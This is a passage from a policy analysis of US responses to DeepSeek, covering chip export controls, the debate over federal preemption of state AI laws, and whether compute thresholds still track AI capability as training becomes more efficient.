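Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a similar argument about other countries. The Diffusion Framework let 18 allied countries import advanced chips easily and, by the American Action Forum's count, restricted more than 150 others. In May 2025 Sacks criticised it for limiting the spread of American technology abroad. He feared that countries that couldn't buy enough American chips would build their AI industries on Chinese ones.

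Nvidia stood to lose H20 sales to China that had earned it $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. Losing that market would also give Huawei the revenue to become a stronger competitor elsewhere. Sacks, a venture capitalist, shares a general interest in the growth of American technology companies. The US government also gained a financial interest in August 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

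These interests don't make the argument wrong, but one weakness is that dependence gives Washington power over China only if Washington is willing to stop the sales, and each time it does, Chinese buyers learn that they need another supplier. Rhodium Group therefore describes the policy as a bet that dependence will turn into leverage.

Other critics warned that American companies might be financing the Chinese AI that would make them obsolete, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The record before 2025 also weakens Huang's argument. Nvidia legally sold hundreds of thousands of H20s to China, but Huawei kept developing its Ascend chips, though it might have advanced faster without that competition.

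### How American policy changed

The Trump administration tightened the controls in April 2025 and then loosened them several times. In November 2026 it tightened them again.

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for H20 exports to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department announces the end of the Diffusion Framework | Looser |
| July 2025 | Government tells Nvidia it can resume H20 sales | Looser |
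| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 exports | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on remote access and five high-risk countries | Tighter |
| 23 November 2026 | Listing of Megaspeed and six other companies | Tighter |

**The H20 ban and its reversal.** At his Senate hearing in January 2025, Howard Lutnick complained that DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips. "It's got to end", he said. On 9 April, with Lutnick now commerce secretary, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned Chinese buyers might put the chips in a supercomputer. Supporters of the controls had asked for this step after R1, but DeepSeek was not part of the reason Nvidia reported.

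The new policy lasted only three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration quietly changed course in July and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Lutnick adopted Nvidia's argument, telling CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Six months earlier, he had named DeepSeek as a reason to cut off Nvidia's chips.

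On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework. It said the framework stifled innovation, damaged diplomatic relations and put American companies at a disadvantage. These reasons were close to Sacks's argument and did not depend on DeepSeek.

The decision mostly affected countries other than China, which was still subject to separate controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the government promised a replacement but never fully established one. The framework remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

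Trade bargaining also changed the rules, for reasons that had little to do with either lesson drawn from DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own at least half of. China announced new controls on rare earths on 9 October. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, each side agreed to suspend its measures, the American one until 9 November 2026, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

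In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for giving the US government 25% of the revenue. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. It is far more powerful than the H20, whose sale to China the same administration had stopped eight months earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had refused applications to export such chips to China unless there was a strong reason to approve them. They would now judge each application on its merits, if the exporter met several conditions:

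- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American users.
- The exports could not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The bureau said the change was needed to preserve American technological superiority and leadership in AI. It did not mention DeepSeek or the hope of keeping China dependent. Officials also seem to have accepted part of the case for controls, because one of the conditions, the 50% cap, was meant to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's.

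By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two companies had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licensing records public in November. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that the records included approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Defense Department says both companies have ties to the Chinese military.

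Far fewer chips reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China had received "very few" H200s, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At $20,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips, but the number was probably lower because H200s are among the more expensive chips of their generation. H200 sales therefore did little to test Huang's theory, which requires Chinese companies to rely on American chips in large numbers.

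### The rules of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. Brookings listed this in January 2025 as a reason to doubt the controls, while the House Select Committee on China saw it as a gap to close. Officials took up the committee's view on 31 May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. That requirement dated from 2023 and covered the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could still rent computing time from a foreign data center that owned them.

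By August a small group in the administration was drafting a rule against this, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made four main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data center, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
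- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed.
- Chip factories and packaging companies face stricter checks when they make advanced chips for designers in countries that need a licence.
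- The Diffusion Framework formally ends.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For one chip, this measure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H800 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for some 15,800 units, and 12 million units equal about 760 such chips:

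12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would count as 32 million units, 2.7 times the limit. The rule would have slowed V3 but not prevented it, because a company that rented just under the limit and used the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did could still train a similar model in about five months. The rule would restrict the training and serving of much larger models more, because the bureau adds together data centers that operate as a single network. A company could try to rent from several unconnected data centers, but it could not easily combine them for one large training run.

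The rule leaves room for sales because officials will consider licences case by case. It also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

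Officials concluded that the problem was loopholes in the controls, not the controls themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. Neither the press release nor the summary at the head of the rule mentions DeepSeek. Moolenaar, whose committee had devoted a report to the company, didn't name it either when he welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

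Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Officials had been arguing over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. According to reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. It then reportedly delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. If the reports are accurate, Nvidia influenced how the rules were enforced as well as how they were made.

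On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. The department will normally refuse licences to supply them. Pereira, in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, attributed the decision to fears of chip diversion. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that they had diverted any chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

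On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling H200s to China despite holding approvals for further sales, and it left such sales out of its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

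Many members of Congress wanted to go further. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described several bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. According to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026), the two companies had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill.

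On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, to the defence bill. The act would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not yet passed the package, and the administration could still license H200s case by case.

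## The case that domestic AI rules handicap American developers

On 27 January 2025, as investors sold Nvidia's shares, David Sacks wrote on X that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

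By early April 2025, the vice president, OpenAI and a think tank scholar had made fuller arguments against AI rules. The White House and members of Congress then used similar arguments against state laws.

### A short lead and a one-sided cost

Sacks's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The American lead over China is now only months.
2. Rules cost developers time and money.
3. China will not impose the same rules on its own developers.
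4. American rules therefore hand part of the lead to China.

DeepSeek supports only the first premise. In June 2025 Sacks told a technology conference that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and that people had been wrong a year earlier to think the United States could do more or less what it wanted. According to CIO Dive, he also disputed reports that R1 was much cheaper than American models, so his case didn't depend on V3's widely publicized price.

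A delay matters more when the lead is short. If a rule made American developers wait a month before each release, they would lose about 4% of a two-year lead but a quarter of a four-month lead. The loss would happen only once, though, because developers can work on the next model while they wait. A rule that slowed research itself would do more damage over time. If it made research 5% slower, American companies would lose a month of progress every 20 months. Even then, a four-month lead would last more than six years if nothing else changed.

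Sacks didn't estimate how much Biden's order hindered American developers. It mainly required them to report very large training runs. OpenAI introduced o1 during the almost 15 months the order was in effect, about four months before DeepSeek matched it with R1. American companies might have moved faster without the order, but R1 is not evidence that they would have.

The third premise was disputed from the start. Meyer objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. This objection works if those regulations burden Chinese developers about as much as American rules burden American developers, even if the rules themselves differ.

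A short lead is also a reason to extend it in other ways. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, also called DeepSeek a wake-up call, but wrote that it "doesn't change the strategy". He wanted the United States to innovate faster and tighten chip controls. A longer lead would leave room for safety rules, as Amodei hoped.

### Three kinds of rule

Sacks was criticising a federal order that Trump had already revoked. Others applied the same reasoning to state laws and to limits on open-weight models, often without distinguishing between the two.

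| Kind of rule | Example | Status on 20 January 2025 | Feared effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting on large training runs | Biden's executive order | Revoked that day | Slower work at the leading American companies |
| State laws on discrimination and liability | Colorado's AI Act; California's SB 1047 | Colorado's not yet in effect; SB 1047 vetoed in 2024 | Legal costs that differ from state to state |
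| Limits on open-weight release | The ENFORCE Act, a bill in Congress | Never passed | Users abroad turn to Chinese open models |

Of these examples, only Biden's order applied to American developers while DeepSeek was building V3 and R1, so the others can't explain why DeepSeek caught up. The case against them is a prediction about what such rules would do later.

Ball made that forecast about state laws on 28 January 2025. He accepted that many state bills were harmless. He was mainly concerned about bills against algorithmic discrimination, which at least a dozen states were considering. He compared the paperwork they would require to that of the European Union's AI Act. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had complained of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed his state's version.

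A Texas bill would have gone further by creating an AI regulator that could issue binding rules. Ball expected California and New York to respond by creating their own regulators, each with different rules.

Such laws affect companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has to avoid discrimination whether its model comes from OpenAI or DeepSeek, so the burden on users gives Chinese models no obvious advantage. It could still slow AI adoption in the United States, and Ball thought adoption mattered more than any single model.

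Limits on open weights would help China more directly. Ball recalled that the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models, nearly became part of the annual defence bill in 2024. At the time, Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models openly. If the government had stopped Meta, anyone who wanted to run and modify a strong model would have had to use a Chinese one.

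DeepSeek is good evidence for this concern because its R1 model was already a Chinese alternative. Ball accepted that open weights carry risks, since users can remove the safeguards. But he thought neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks, though he expected this might change.

### Outrunning China

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, gave Congress the broadest version of the argument on 8 April 2025. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told the House subcommittee that also heard Allen and Fist that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Besides DeepSeek, he noted that within two months of R1's release, Alibaba and Tencent had announced models they said were as good or better, and the Chinese startup Manus had released an AI agent.

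Thierer concluded that the United States couldn't contain China and would have to outrun it. In an essay attached to his testimony, he supported this with Ball's remark that policy can reduce China's computing power but can't weaken the minds of its best researchers. Ball had defended the chip controls immediately after making that remark. Thierer didn't reject the controls completely either. He thought they would still slow Chinese developers in the short term, but he wanted Washington to put more effort into removing obstacles at home.

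He considered state and local AI rules perhaps the greatest of these obstacles, and asked Congress to override or pause almost 1,000 pending proposals. He also wanted to keep open-source AI free of restrictions, attract more foreign engineers and increase the energy supply. He blamed Democrats for fearful rhetoric about AI, and Republicans for attacking big technology companies and skilled immigration.

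His precedent was the internet of the 1990s, when a Republican Congress and the Clinton administration agreed on light rules and American companies came to dominate. This shows that American companies can lead under light rules, but it is weaker evidence that they would not have led under stricter ones, because China had no comparable internet industry at the time.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, agreed with Thierer. Hendrix and Lennett quoted him as saying that the country could not afford to "stifle our innovators with burdensome regulations" while China raced ahead with fewer constraints. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, also thought Washington was holding American AI back, but she blamed cuts to research. The Trump administration had dismissed thousands of technical specialists and cancelled research grants, and universities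 were admitting fewer doctoral students. Either explanation could account for a narrower American lead, so DeepSeek's models don't show which one is right.

Vice President JD Vance had already made the case for light rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions, according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. Vance named neither DeepSeek nor China, though commentators often group the speech with the reaction to DeepSeek. According to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted online by lmmx (2025), he spoke mostly about growth, jobs and European rules. He also made an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China, which was that regulation protects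 large companies from smaller rivals and that governments should be suspicious when a market leader asks for safety rules.

Vance's account of American success is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Vance attributed the country's lead to an "open regulatory environment" that had encouraged investment, according to VOA, the American government broadcaster. But Biden's order had been in force for most of the previous 15 months. If the environment was still open enough to produce a lead, the order can't have done very much damage.

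### OpenAI's proposal to the White House

OpenAI submitted its proposals on 13 March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in the submission that R1 was at best as capable as several American models. He thought the model was important because it showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

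Lehane argued that state laws would help China through "regulatory arbitrage". States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so a law that applies to both may in practice constrain only the Americans. This is a better argument than Sacks's, because it would hold even if China had strict rules of its own. It applies best to laws on how developers train and test models. It is weaker for laws on the use of AI, because a state can easily enforce those against a local employer or hospital, whoever made the model.

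OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer to work with the Commerce Department, which would test models for national security risks and share classified information about threats. In return, participants would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules and counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. In a footnote, he acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

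Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI invoked China and DeepSeek while asking for protection from state bills. OpenAI would have benefited directly from that protection, since it was one of the few companies that SB 1047 would have covered.

OpenAI also used DeepSeek to argue about copyright. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any data they like and American companies can't rely on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The same reasoning could be used against almost any law that costs American companies money and that China lacks, so showing that a particular rule is a mistake also requires comparing its cost with its benefit.

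OpenAI asked the government to keep the chip controls on China and suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. Many companies and research groups took similar positions. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found that the responses to the White House converged on export controls and on federal preemption, under which federal law would override state AI laws.

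### The moratorium and the Senate vote

By June 2025 Republicans had included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in their main tax and spending bill. Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws made it harder for American companies to compete with China, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

A Senate committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States that restricted AI could lose their share of $500 million in new funding from a broadband programme, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a later version put all of the programme's $42 billion at risk.

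Much of the opposition came from Republicans. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, reported that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that states had passed laws to protect children and performers while Congress had not. She and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of these laws, but their deal collapsed during the Senate's voting session, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

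The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests, because nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. But the vote showed that few senators would block state protections for the sake of competing with China when Congress had nothing to replace them with.

According to Reason, nearly 100 state AI laws remained in force and nearly 1,000 more bills were pending. Critics usually cited the larger number. In January 2026 Sacks told an audience at Davos that the United States could lose the AI race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Most of those 1,200 were probably bills, and many bills never become law. These counts don't measure the burden on developers, since one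 demanding law can burden them more than hundreds of the harmless ones Ball described.

### Trump's order on state laws

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It declared that American companies were in a race with "adversaries" and had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order doesn't name China or DeepSeek.

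Trump gave three reasons for acting against state laws. He said that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups. He claimed that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that Colorado's law might even force models to give false answers. He also objected that some states regulate business beyond their borders. Only the first reason is close to the argument Sacks had drawn from DeepSeek.

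The order gave several officials tasks:

- The attorney general had to form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
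- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress to override conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, most matters concerning data centers, or states' own use of AI.

The exception for child safety answered one of Blackburn's objections to the moratorium. But the order couldn't cancel any state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president lacked that authority. OpenAI had made much the same point in its footnote nine months earlier.

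### Preemption in December 2026

A year after the order, Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state law.

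Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, but Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court ruled. The new law is based mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had wanted a simpler law since 2024, long before Trump's order.

Obernolte worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on the June 2026 draft of a federal AI bill. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group criticised the draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

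The two also sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI and protect minors. The bill is therefore much narrower than Thierer's proposal to override or pause almost 1,000 bills, and it would not affect many of the discrimination rules that worried Ball.

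On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stay in force if it protected people more than the federal one. Developers would lose much of what they wanted from preemption, because a company could still face stricter rules in California than in Texas. Courts might also have to decide which state laws are more protective.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so any preemption law will need Democratic votes.

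### Kimi K3 and federal approval of releases

Sacks returned to his January 2025 argument in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on several tests. He no longer held the title of AI czar but co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he wrote on X that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and warned that this was "how you lose the AI race."

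Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Sacks preferred "permissionless innovation", with targeted measures against particular risks. Like Thierer, he used the internet as his example. In a statement to Axios, he also blamed companies seeking "regulatory capture" (rules that serve their own interests), much as Vance had in Paris.

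Sacks's argument fits Anthropic's proposal better than it fitted Biden's order. The order required developers to report training runs, which need not delay a model. The proposal would require approval, which could delay a model by weeks or stop it. Even so, Kimi K3 is evidence only that the American lead is small. Anthropic's proposal had not been adopted, so it can't have helped Moonshot catch up. Moonshot also caught up 18 months after Trump revoked the order that Sacks blamed for holding Americans back.

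Axios replied to Sacks that American regulators can't directly control a Chinese company's release of an open-weight model. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

This partly supports Sacks's argument. Suppose regulators block an American model because it could help criminals break into computer systems, and a Chinese company then publishes an equally capable one. The American developer has lost its sales, and the public was protected only until the Chinese release gave criminals a model they could use instead.

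But lighter rules at home wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model either, so the United States would still need defences against it. Blocking a similar American model could gain valuable time to prepare them, for example by repairing software that such a model might attack. The amount of time depends on the American lead. If China is three to six months behind, blocking the American model gains at most about that long, and if a Chinese model is already level, it gains nothing. A short lead therefore weakens the safety case for federal approval and also increases the harm to American competitiveness. Supporters of chip controls can answer that this is a reason to lengthen the lead.

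American authorities also have some power over a Chinese model after its release. They can regulate the American cloud companies that offer it and the businesses that use it. They can also stop federal agencies from buying it, as the House Select Committee on China wanted to do with Chinese models in 2025. These measures would not stop a criminal who had downloaded the weights.

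## The claim that efficient training breaks compute thresholds

A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. V3 cast doubt on this because it performed about as well as GPT-4o, although its training compute was well below both the European threshold and the one in Biden's order. Van der Geest (2025), of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, concluded in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that DeepSeek had undermined the basis of such thresholds, because R1 matched larger models with far less compute.

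Better training methods are only one way to build a capable model with little training compute. A developer can also copy a stronger model, add reinforcement learning, or let the finished model use more computing power on each question. DeepSeek's releases involved all four, and lawmakers who wanted to keep compute thresholds would need a different remedy for each.

### How well compute predicts capability

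Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the link across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. They fitted this equation, after correcting the scores for guessing:

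ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term measures the effect of better methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term measures the effect of a company's own methods and data, and the remainder is whatever is particular to one model. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

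Differences in compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the models of ten major developers. Even within one company, some models were more than 40 times as compute-efficient as others.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier. It accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model from the sample's first year and 88% for the best model at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between those two models, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Compute is therefore a poor way to rank ordinary models but a much better guide to where the most capable ones will come from, and those are the models lawmakers set their thresholds to find.

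The frontier result depends on very few models, and the researchers used an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute because OpenAI doesn't publish it. When they left out such estimates, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. They also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they couldn't count the computing power these models use while answering. When they put those models back, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The study is therefore better evidence about models like V3 than about reasoning models like R1.

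Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, the lowest figure among the ten major developers. The statistical uncertainty is large enough that DeepSeek may have had no advantage. The estimate also depends on how one counts the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Counting all of V3's parameters, instead of only those active on each token, would make V3 look far less efficient than it was.

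Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, used a broader measure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks to score 179 models on one scale of capability. Scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training compute. But newer models reached the same score with much less compute than older ones, which is the main problem for a fixed threshold.

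### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model is, but they can't measure this before the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) explained in *Training Compute Thresholds* how training compute provides an indirect estimate. According to scaling laws, models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them, and more people come to rely on them. Each of these steps is imprecise, so Heim and Koessler considered compute a crude guide to capability and an even cruder guide to risk.

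The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins and count it afterwards, and cloud companies can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the rule usually ends up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Without threshold rules, governments usually learned about a new model when its developer announced it.

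Other measures come too late for this purpose, because testing requires a finished model and user counts are available only after release. Heim and Koessler therefore proposed compute as a first filter. Developers of models above the threshold would have to notify the government and test those models, and the results would determine which safety measures they needed.

### Better methods and the drift of a fixed line

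As training methods improve, capabilities that once required compute above a threshold become available below it. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = ln 10 / ln r

If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 1.7 years (ln 10 / ln 4 = 2.30 / 1.39). A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need only 10²⁵, so a developer could reach it without meeting a threshold set at 10²⁶.

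Amodei's figure seems to include cheaper and better hardware, which lowers the price of an operation but not the number of operations needed. If so, the FLOP needed for training would fall more slowly than his figure implies. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* used an estimate for improvements in training methods alone, which has the compute needed halving every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes 3.3 halvings, or 2.2 years.

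More recent estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues described a model's capability with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation used the same methods. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. Using k from Llama 2 alone, the factor would be 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone, it would be 20.

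Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, including improvements in post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That figure averages several levels of capability, using weights that the author chose by judgement.

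| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

A regulator could correct for this by using "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. But if experts can't agree whether the yearly gain is threefold or sixtyfold, companies would have good grounds to dispute the correction. It is easier to count operations and revise the threshold from time to time.

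The drift may also be slower for developers with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, developers who train small models will gain less from new methods than those who train large ones. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the European threshold.

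Epoch AI was uneasy about its own estimate for a related reason. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs aren't that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text that other models had generated.

### Learning from another model

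In distillation, a small "student" model takes little compute to train because it imitates a larger "teacher" whose training has already used much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. A full count would include the compute for training the teacher, running it to produce material for the student, and training the student. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind, pointed out that current policies typically count only the student's training.

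The six small models that DeepSeek published with R1 owe much of their reasoning ability to R1. A regulator who counted only the compute used to train them would miss the compute that went into V3 and R1.

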